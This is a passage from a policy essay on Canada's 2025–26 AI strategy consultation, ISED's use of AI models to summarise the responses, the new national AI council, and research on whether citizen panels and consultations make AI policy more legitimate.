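In October, 41 organisations and more than 120 individuals signed an open letter rejecting the sprint. They asked ministers to rewrite the survey. They also asked them to extend the deadline to 2 February 2026 and appoint a more representative task force, according to the Centre for Free Expression's *CFE joins call for Carney government to implement better consultation* (2025). The signatories refused to take part in what they called a "facade for manufacturing consent", according to Citizen Lab (2025), a research group at the University of Toronto. The letter eventually had 275 signatories.

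The digital rights group OpenMedia shared the letter's concerns but still took part, sending in its *AI Strategy Consultation 30 Day National Sprint submission*. If all 275 signatories had filled in the survey, they would have made up only about 2% of respondents. But ISED also received nearly 300 longer policy papers and summarised those from non-governmental organisations separately. A few more papers from human rights lawyers might have made a difference to that summary. By taking part, however, the lawyers would have helped ministers present the process as inclusive.

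In January 2026 critics of the sprint launched an alternative consultation. It welcomed anything from notes of a neighbourhood discussion to expert analysis, according to *Civil Society Launches People’s Consultation on AI* (2026) from ICLMG, a coalition of civil liberties groups. The organisers supplied background reading and guides for running local meetings. They extended the deadline from 15 March to 23 March, which kept the consultation open nearly twice as long as the government's sprint.

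The People's Consultation received 65 submissions, according to Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026). The Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association asked for compulsory equity and human rights assessments of public-sector AI, and for openness about AI in immigration, policing and national security. Another group wanted to tax companies that benefit from adopting AI. Several submissions raised job losses. The organisers identified 12 submissions as local "micro-consultations", according to an email by Marita (2026), whose group sent in one of the 12. More than 65 people therefore probably took part, but the organisers gave no total in their message to ministers.

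The People's Consultation asked broader questions and gave participants more help than the government's consultation did, but it reached far fewer people. It also drew mainly on people who already opposed the government's approach, so it can't show what most Canadians want. Its organisers sent the submissions to ministers on 30 March, about two months before the strategy appeared. By then, officials and ministers may already have made most of the important choices.

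### A summary written with four AI models

ISED used AI models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to sort the survey answers and the task force's 32 reports into themes. People then checked and refined the results. Officials also took some of the summary's wording directly from the models' output. They disclosed this in a paragraph that they printed twice, with slightly different wording, which suggests careless editing.

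ISED says its system put at least 90% of responses in the right category. A system could reach that figure and still misfile every response expressing a particular minority view. For example, if 1,000 of the 64,600 answers concerned wrongful refusals of benefits and the models misfiled all of them, the error would affect only 1.5% of answers. ISED consulted outside researchers, who suggested a way to look for important minority opinions, but it did not publish accuracy figures for each theme.

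The main benefit was speed. At a minute per answer, one person would need about 1,080 hours, or 27 working weeks, to read and label all 64,600. Seven people could do it in a month, although comparing their labels and writing the report would take longer. The strategy came out seven months after the consultation closed, so the government had time to have people read every answer.

In *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, Blair Attard-Frost, a political scientist at the University of Alberta, criticises ISED for not publishing its prompts or its procedures for human review, and for not letting respondents keep their answers out of the models. Attard-Frost also points out that three of the four models came from American companies, even though the strategy is about Canadian sovereignty.

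The law professor Michael Geist, in *An Illusion of Consensus*, compared ISED's summary of the task force's work with the 32 reports and found that officials had left out most of the disagreements. Everyone on the task force thought trust was essential, but some members wanted rules soon, while others warned that broad rules would slow adoption and hurt Canadian firms. In the summary, officials presented trust as a settled goal. Geist also found that they had toned down complaints about slow government and the shortage of Canadian capital.

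Geist used ChatGPT and Perplexity to summarise the reports, so his comparison has the same weakness as ISED's. But a reporter at the technology news site BetaKit read all 348 pages for *We read every submission from Canada’s AI task force*, and the article supports Geist on regulation. Daniel Debow, chair of the business-backed group Build Canada, wanted "clear and lightweight" rules. Mary Wells, an engineering dean, wanted an independent regulator or commissioner to monitor the government's use of AI, and a ban on uses with severe and poorly understood risks. Doyin Adeyemi, the law student on the task force, wanted an audit of government AI that would include its effects on equality.

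ISED reduced this to "widespread support" for ethical safeguards and "streamlined regulatory frameworks". Debow and Wells could both accept that wording, because it leaves out what they disagree about. The vagueness may have come from the models, or officials may have preferred it. Scassa notes that a human summariser can obscure a dispute just as well.

Scassa found a similar softening between the body of the summary and its conclusion. Respondents had called for "meaningful regulation" and penalties, but in the conclusion officials stressed standards, audits and literacy. She slightly overstates the change, because the conclusion does include a call for strict liability laws, under security. It doesn't mention bias or equity at all, although in the body officials had recorded concerns about biased systems and proposals for audits and for funding tied to equity.

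ISED acknowledged that the public was divided between optimism and scepticism but didn't say how many people were on each side. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* searched the raw answers for keywords to estimate the split. Words about economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries and words about harms in 34.6%. Ethical harms came up in 32%, environmental harms in 27% and productivity in 21%.

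Keyword counts are crude because someone who writes that "ethics rules would kill investment" counts towards both ethical harm and economic growth. Still, the almost equal counts are striking, since the questions prompted people to discuss companies and investment much more than harm. Solomon's office did not tell BetaKit how the department had weighted the responses.

Researchers could make these criticisms only because ISED released the raw answers and all the task force reports. Scassa thinks other departments should do the same. Departments would also make their summaries more useful by counting how many answers take each main position and by checking a separate sample of answers for each theme, including rare themes.

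### What reached the June 2026 strategy

In the strategy's foreword, Solomon credited more than 11,000 submissions and the task force, and said the result was the "pragmatic and prudent approach Canadians told us they wanted". In BetaKit's count, the public talked about benefits and harms almost equally, so he could have said this of many different strategies.

| Request in the consultation | Result in the strategy |
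|---|---|
| Canadian computing power and support for leading companies | Accepted, with large sums attached |
| AI literacy and training | Accepted, with some funding |
| Stronger privacy law | Promised, and a bill followed |
| Audits and certification | Mostly voluntary |
| Binding rules for high-risk AI | No commitment |
| Support for Indigenous leadership and infrastructure | Supported in principle, without specific funding |

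The accepted requests are poor evidence of public influence because ministers had already named adoption, Canadian champions, sovereign infrastructure and trust as the subjects for discussion before the sprint. A better test would be a request that many people made but ministers had not planned for. The closest example is binding rules for high-risk AI, which the government did not commit to, according to experts in The Walrus' *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It* (2026).

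Cynthia Khoo, a lawyer who helped organise the People's Consultation, noted that "human rights" never appears in the strategy and that only one of its six pillars deals with protection. Maroussia Lévesque, a researcher at Harvard, welcomed the strategy's plans to attract talent and work with allies but said it left people "on the receiving end of AI systems unprotected".

Canada's ministers did not have to follow the survey, since its respondents were self-selected and a consultation is not a vote. They also had advice from Debow and others against heavy regulation. But they never published a draft, so nobody can tell whether the consultation changed the text. People in Britain could see ministers abandon the opt-out, but Canadian respondents who asked for binding rules could see only that the final text had none. They could not tell whether anyone had considered such rules or why the government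 decided against them.

### The national AI council

On 2 October 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, created a council to advise on how the strategy should develop, though ministers remain responsible for decisions. The council has 13 members, according to *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). Its subjects include adoption, national champions, sovereign infrastructure, safety, democracy and making sure all Canadians prosper from AI.

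*Carney picks big-name researchers and investors for new AI advisory council* (Hemmadi, 2026) describes a group made up largely of prominent researchers and investors. Members include Jordan Jacobs, whose venture capital firm was an early investor in Cohere, an adviser to the consulting firm McKinsey, a former banker and a former national security adviser. Ajay Agrawal and Patrick Pichette are also members, and both worked on scaling up companies and attracting investment when they served on the task force. Bengio and Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI alignment and governance, are on the council too, so frontier safety has well-known advocates there. No member represents a union or a group of people affected by AI decisions.

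BNN Bloomberg's *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role'* (2026) reports that this is at least the fourth AI advisory council the Liberal government has appointed. One of the others, from 2019, was already supposed to advise on carrying out the new strategy. Carney will help set the new council's agenda, which should make the council harder for departments to ignore but also limits its independence. Members can give him unwelcome answers, but they have less control over which questions they discuss, and the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed saw agenda-setting as one of the main channels of influence.

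A campaign called AI by All objected to the council's membership within two weeks. In its open letter, *Canada's National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*, the campaign welcomes the existing members' expertise but says the council lacks knowledge of social policy, mental health, the environment and how inequality becomes entrenched. It asks for a separate process designed with First Nations, Inuit and Métis governments, and for representatives of civil society, labour, disability communities, young people, independent media and others. Giving each group a seat would add about nine people to a council of 13. Carney could reasonably say that this would make the council unwieldy, but he could also replace some of its investors.

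The campaigners may object that LawZero, the non-profit where Bengio is scientific director, does not fill the gap because it does technical research and does not speak for benefit claimants or workers. It is unclear how many people agree with them. A copy of the campaign's website saved on 14 October showed zero signatures, perhaps because the letter was new or the counter had not loaded. The letter is therefore not evidence of broad support, unlike the 2025 protest, which had 275 signatories. Anyone can still check the letter's main factual complaint against the 13 names.

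## Whether public participation makes AI policy more legitimate

People who want a broader Canadian AI council, or who ran their own consultation because they rejected the government's, assume that a strategy becomes more legitimate when more people help shape it. That is hard to test because "legitimate" has two meanings. Philosophers usually call a government legitimate if it has a right to rule, which gives people a reason to obey its decisions even when they disagree. Social scientists often call a decision legitimate if people believe it was fair and are willing to accept it, which can be measured.

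Legitimacy can mean that the public accepts what a government does or that the government has the right to do it, and a government can have one without the other. Before the Dutch benefit scandal broke, most Dutch people probably had no complaint about how the tax authority checked claims, but the authority still had no right to treat parents as it did. A minister may also consult everyone affected and answer every objection, and the public may still hate the result. Surveys measure whether people believe a government is legitimate, so a government that staged a convincing but empty consultation could do well in them.

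### Input, throughput and output

Political scientists often judge legitimacy by three tests. The German scholar Fritz Scharpf proposed the first two. Input legitimacy comes from participation by the people, and output legitimacy comes from policies that work for the people. Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* added throughput legitimacy, which depends on how effective, accountable, transparent and inclusive the process between input and output is, and how open it is to outside groups.

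Suppose a government plans to use software to detect benefit fraud. The input test is whether claimants had a say in the decision to use it. The throughput test is whether officials published the advice they received, declared conflicts of interest and answered objections. The output test is whether the software catches fraud without denying benefits to many honest people. A committee of excellent engineers might pass the output test but fail the input test because it didn't consult claimants.

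Good results and public participation can each partly make up for a lack of the other, but a good process can't make up for a lack of either. Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, still considers throughput, the quality of the process, indispensable. Canada's consultation sprint shows why. It drew a record number of responses, but critics objected largely to the rushed timetable and the way officials summarised the answers.

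### Arnstein's ladder

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American urban programmes, published "A Ladder of Citizen Participation". It ranks eight levels of participation by how much power people actually have over the result, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top.

| Group | Rungs, from lowest to highest | A possible example in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Non-participation | Manipulation, therapy | Ministers choose supporters to endorse a finished strategy |
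| Tokenism | Informing, consultation, placation | Officials collect comments or give critics a few advisory seats |
| Citizen power | Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | Claimants and officials vote together on whether to use fraud software |

Most national consultations on AI are at the "consultation" level of Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, and the EU's Advisory Forum is closer to "placation". At both levels, people can give their views, but officials can ignore them.

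The ladder is less useful for judging who should have the power. If a government let 200 self-selected campaigners write its AI strategy, they would be on the top rung and everyone else would have no say. Giving participants that much power therefore does little for the rest of the public unless they can plausibly act on the public's behalf, which depends on how the government chooses them.

### Why 11,000 volunteers are not a sample

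If a pollster picks 1,000 adults at random, all of them answer, and half want binding rules on AI, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000), or about 3 percentage points. Roughly 95 of 100 such polls would come within 3 points of the true national figure.

A random sample of 11,000 people would have a margin of error of just under 1 percentage point. That margin doesn't apply when 11,000 people volunteer their views, as in Canada's sprint, because people who reply differ from people who don't. Suppose 40% of adults want binding rules and are twice as likely to reply as everyone else. They will send 80 of every 140 replies, so the consultation will show 57% support for rules that most people don't want. With 110,000 replies collected the same way, the figure would still be 57%.

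Pollsters face a milder version of this problem, since many people refuse to take part. But they know whom they tried to reach and can correct for some of the gaps. Officials who post a questionnaire on a website often don't know who saw it, so they can't treat the percentages in the results as public opinion. They can still learn a great deal from the replies, because a caseworker who describes a fault in benefits software may be right even if nobody else mentions it.

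A mini-public is a group of citizens chosen by lottery who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. A group of 100 measures public opinion poorly, because the margin of error would be about 10 points even if everyone invited agreed to come, and most people decline. For Belgium's panel on AI, organisers sent 16,200 invitations to fill 60 places, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit*. Organisers usually balance the volunteers by traits such as age, sex and region, but they can't easily correct for traits they haven't measured, such as confidence in speaking or interest in technology.

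The 100 people instead offer considered judgment. A panel member can spend several days on who should pay when an AI system causes harm, while someone answering a poll may spend 20 seconds on it. The panel member can also question a lawyer and a developer, listen to someone who was wrongly refused a benefit by software, and change their mind. Ministers then learn what a varied group of people would recommend once they understood the subject, and why.

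A larger panel is still more likely to include people from small minorities. If a minority makes up 5% of the population, a randomly chosen panel of 12 has a 54% chance of including none of its members, compared with 0.6% for a panel of 100. Organisers of small panels therefore have to reserve places or accept that some groups will be missing.

### Should citizens chosen by lottery decide?

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, wants citizens chosen by lottery to hold real legislative power. In *Open Democracy* (2020), she argues that elections favour people with money, connections and confidence, while a lottery gives everyone an equal chance of taking part in government. She also thinks that a varied group solves problems better than a group of similar people, however clever. A panel on welfare software might include a nurse, a warehouse worker and a claimant, who would notice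 different faults.

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, calls letting a citizen panel decide policy a shortcut. Suppose a panel votes 70 to 30 to let welfare offices use fraud software. Millions of people who never heard the evidence must live with the decision. They can't assume the panel shares their opinion, because its members changed their views as they learned. They also can't vote the members out. Lafont thinks this requires the public to defer blindly. Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, quote her conclusion: "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many."

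Supporters of lotteries can reply that voters already defer to members of parliament on most laws, and that a panel could publish its reasons and send major proposals to a referendum. But voters can remove their representatives, and parties have to defend their plans in public for years. Lafont does think mini-publics are useful for challenging majority opinion and starting debate. Her objection is much weaker if a panel only advises on an AI strategy, but such a panel would not have the power that Landemore wants it to have.

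The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI, from design to use. He argues that many of these decisions don't require special democratic approval, and that legislatures, regulators and courts already govern the ones that do. He adds that participation takes time and money, which can create new injustices, and that participants may overlook important moral problems. He also thinks participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to ask for it, and would rather make the agencies that carry out policy more democratic.

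Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to sceptics more generally in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*. They describe eight "traps", arguments against democratising AI that seem plausible but rest on misconceptions.

Himmelreich's claim that participation is redundant holds only to the extent that existing institutions work. In the Dutch benefit scandal they failed for years, though he could answer that the Dutch needed a better-informed parliament, not a citizens' panel. His objection about cost applies more to open consultations, which favour people with spare time, than to panels that pay their members and cover childcare. His doubt that AI decisions need democratic approval is strongest for a company designing a photo app and much weaker for a national strategy, in which a government commits public money and decides how it will use AI on its own citizens.

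### What the experiments found

Whether participation makes people more willing to accept decisions is an empirical question, which researchers have tested by describing the same decision to different people and varying who made it. *Process vs. Outcome?* (Werner and Marien, 2020) reports 12 experiments in the Netherlands and Sweden with 5,352 people. In all 12, people judged a participatory process fairer than a decision by representatives alone, even when they disliked the outcome.

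Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, tested mini-publics on the people hardest to win over, those who disagree with the decision. They asked 1,309 Irish adults whether the state should pay everyone a basic income of €200 a week, then described a fictional decision that always went against the person's own view. A third of participants read about a decision made without a mini-public. Another third read that a mini-public had agreed with them but been overruled. The rest read that a mini-public had recommended against their view and that the final decision followed its advice. The researchers also varied whether parliament or a referendum made the decision.

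In *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022) surveyed 3,102 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. Participants read invented newspaper articles about how the Flemish government would spend an extra €10 million on transport. In some versions, 50 citizens chosen by lottery recommended two measures, and the government adopted both, one or neither. In others, the government decided without a panel.

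| Effect compared with no mini-public | Ireland, scale 0–10 | Flanders, scale 1–7 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness, advice followed | +0.96 | +0.64 |
| Fairness, advice ignored | +0.45 | −0.64 |
| Acceptance, advice followed | +0.58 | +0.45 |
| Acceptance, advice ignored | No clear change | −0.53 |

When governments followed the advice, perceived fairness rose by about a tenth of the scale in both countries. The Irish participants had lost twice, first in the mini-public and then in the final decision, but still thought the process fairer than if parliament or voters had decided without a panel. People with little trust in politicians accounted for most of the benefit, and they are usually the hardest for a government to persuade. A referendum had a larger effect than a mini-public, raising perceived fairness by about 1.5 points and acceptance by 1.2, but few governments would hold one on an AI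 strategy with dozens of parts.

Whether people accept a decision depends more on whether they like the result than on how it was made. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, ran 27 main experiments in Sweden, mostly with secondary school pupils. In nine of them, whole classes received real money, about $290 on average, to either donate to Doctors Without Borders or keep for a party. The procedure for deciding varied between classes. Across the experiments, getting the preferred outcome affected acceptance about twice as much as the procedure did. The experiments mainly compared direct votes with decisions by experts or representatives, so the ratio may differ for mini-publics. But the result suggests that Canadians who wanted binding AI rules would have been much happier with the rules than with a better consultation.

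All the experiments except the classroom ones used short descriptions of imaginary decisions, and every participant learned how the decision was made. In real life, many people never hear that a panel took place. Ireland is unusual because about two thirds of voters had heard of its 2016–18 Citizens' Assembly, which dealt with abortion. A panel on AI standards would probably get far less publicity. The panel's membership may also matter. Van Dijk, Pow and Marien report in *How minipublics can help democracy* that outsiders support a mini-public more when they see its members as people like themselves.

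### When a government ignores the advice

The two mini-public experiments found different effects when politicians ignored the advice. Irish participants still saw the process as somewhat fairer than one without a mini-public, while Flemish participants saw it as less fair, and their trust in the Flemish government fell by about a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale. One possible reason is that the Flemish government had set up the panel itself and then rejected its advice, which may have looked insincere. The Irish participants also had more experience of assemblies whose advice politicians only sometimes follow. Neither experiment was designed to separate these explanations. The Flemish participants came from a volunteer panel with too many older, male and highly educated people, so the exact size of the backlash is uncertain.

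Partial adoption is the most common result in practice, and it may also backfire. When the Flemish government adopted one of the two recommendations, support fell by 0.15 to 0.32 points, depending on the question, though Van Dijk and Lefevere treat this finding as exploratory. They also cite OECD figures on 55 mini-publics, which show that governments carried out all of the recommendations in about four cases in ten, some in five and none in one. If the Flemish effects held everywhere, the average mini-public would raise perceived fairness by only 0.03 to 0.12 points. In a set of 39 Spanish cases of citizen participation, about one in ten led to full adoption and eight in ten to partial adoption. With those proportions, the average effect would be negative.

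This calculation is rough, because a government that adopts nine recommendations out of ten would probably annoy fewer people than one that adopts half. But it shows why a minister who wants to appear fair should be wary of setting up a panel unless ready to act on its advice. In France, the government rejected 53% of the recommendations of the Citizens' Convention for Climate and weakened or changed another 37%, according to figures that Germann and colleagues cite. The record on the output test is also thin. *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?* (Pfeffer, 2026), a dissertation on climate assemblies, includes joint work concluding that assemblies can lead to more ambitious policy but rarely have.

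### The People's Panel on AI

During the week of the Bletchley summit in 2023, the campaign group Connected by Data ran the People's Panel on AI, made up of about a dozen people from across England. Members questioned experts, followed the news from Bletchley, and attended the AI Fringe, a series of public events alongside the summit. Their first recommendation was a global governing body for AI that would include citizens, according to *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023).

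The British government had not commissioned the panel, so it had not promised to respond. Two weeks later, Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (2023) cited a mention of the panel in an environmental charity's write-up of an event on AI and climate change, and asked readers to send other examples. One panel member hoped the process would continue.

The panel's organisers have since gained more access to government than its members have, through Connected by Data's director, Jeni Tennison, who chairs the Responsible AI Advisory Panel. The Government Digital Service says the advisory panel's role is to offer "constructive challenge" from specialists, frontline public workers and civil society. That challenge may well improve decisions, but the advisory panel isn't made up of citizens chosen by lottery.

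### Belgium's citizens' panel

Belgium's foreign ministry organised a citizens' panel on AI while the country held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU. Sixty citizens met for three weekends between February and April 2024. Their nine key messages included calls for Europe to invest more in AI, keep people in an essential role and pay attention to environmental and social effects. *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, by Missions Publiques, the consultancy that ran the sessions, says the citizens produced a general vision rather than specific measures. They wanted stricter rules on deepfakes and human control of decisions than those in the EU's AI Act. Press Club Brussels Europe also reported a gap between the citizens' environmental concerns and EU policy.

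The panel came too late to change the Act, because EU negotiators had agreed on its contents in December 2023. The panel's purpose was to inspire the EU's strategic agenda for 2024–29, which leaders adopted a month after the citizens presented their conclusions. According to the Belgian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Citizen's panel on AI issues*, Belgium's prime minister told the citizens that their conclusions "can feed into" EU policy, and a vice-president of the European Commission said they could inspire all levels of government. The ministry reports no commitment from either of them to adopt any of the nine messages. Maarten Demarsin, one of the organisers, told Democracy Technologies that the panel was not meant to replace legislators.

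Petit and Oleart attended all three weekends and call the exercise "citizenwashing", meaning that officials used citizens to make existing policy look democratic. Their evidence mostly concerns throughput. Organisers gave participants no initial briefing on what AI is, but gave them a reading list that included books by Microsoft's president and a co-founder of DeepMind. More than 40 experts contributed, mostly from research, consulting and business, and Petit and Oleart noted that unions and critical digital rights groups were absent. When participants seemed too negative about AI, organisers changed the experts for the last weekend to "re-balance" the discussion. Participants could discuss how Europe should develop AI, but Petit and Oleart say the organisers took its development for granted in their questions.

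The change of experts is the most damaging of these points, because it suggests that the organisers had a conclusion in mind for the citizens. But the charge of citizenwashing doesn't fit the whole result, because a panel that only endorsed existing policy would not have asked for stricter rules than a law the EU had just agreed. Petit and Oleart could observe only the French-speaking working groups, and some participants may have favoured investment for their own reasons. Organisers could test how much the choice of experts matters by giving two panels the same question and different speakers. If one panel recommended subsidies and the other recommended limits, ministers would know not to treat either answer as the view of informed citizens.

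### A standing assembly

Unlike either of these panels, a permanent body could check a year later what ministers did with its advice. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a proposal for such a body in Scotland, with its own resources. It cites a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute in which 60% of British adults did not feel they had meaningful input into government decisions on AI.

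That figure shows demand for influence, but not necessarily for an assembly. Democracy Technologies reports a small but growing backlash from critics who think assemblies take power from elected politicians, and says their arguments contributed to the British Labour Party dropping its plan to introduce assemblies. A government could meet that objection by keeping the final decision and promising a written answer to every recommendation by a fixed date. It is unknown whether a well-explained refusal would avoid a backlash like the Flemish one. Van Dijk and Lefevere gave their participants no reasons for the government's choice, and list the effect of such explanations as a subject for future research.
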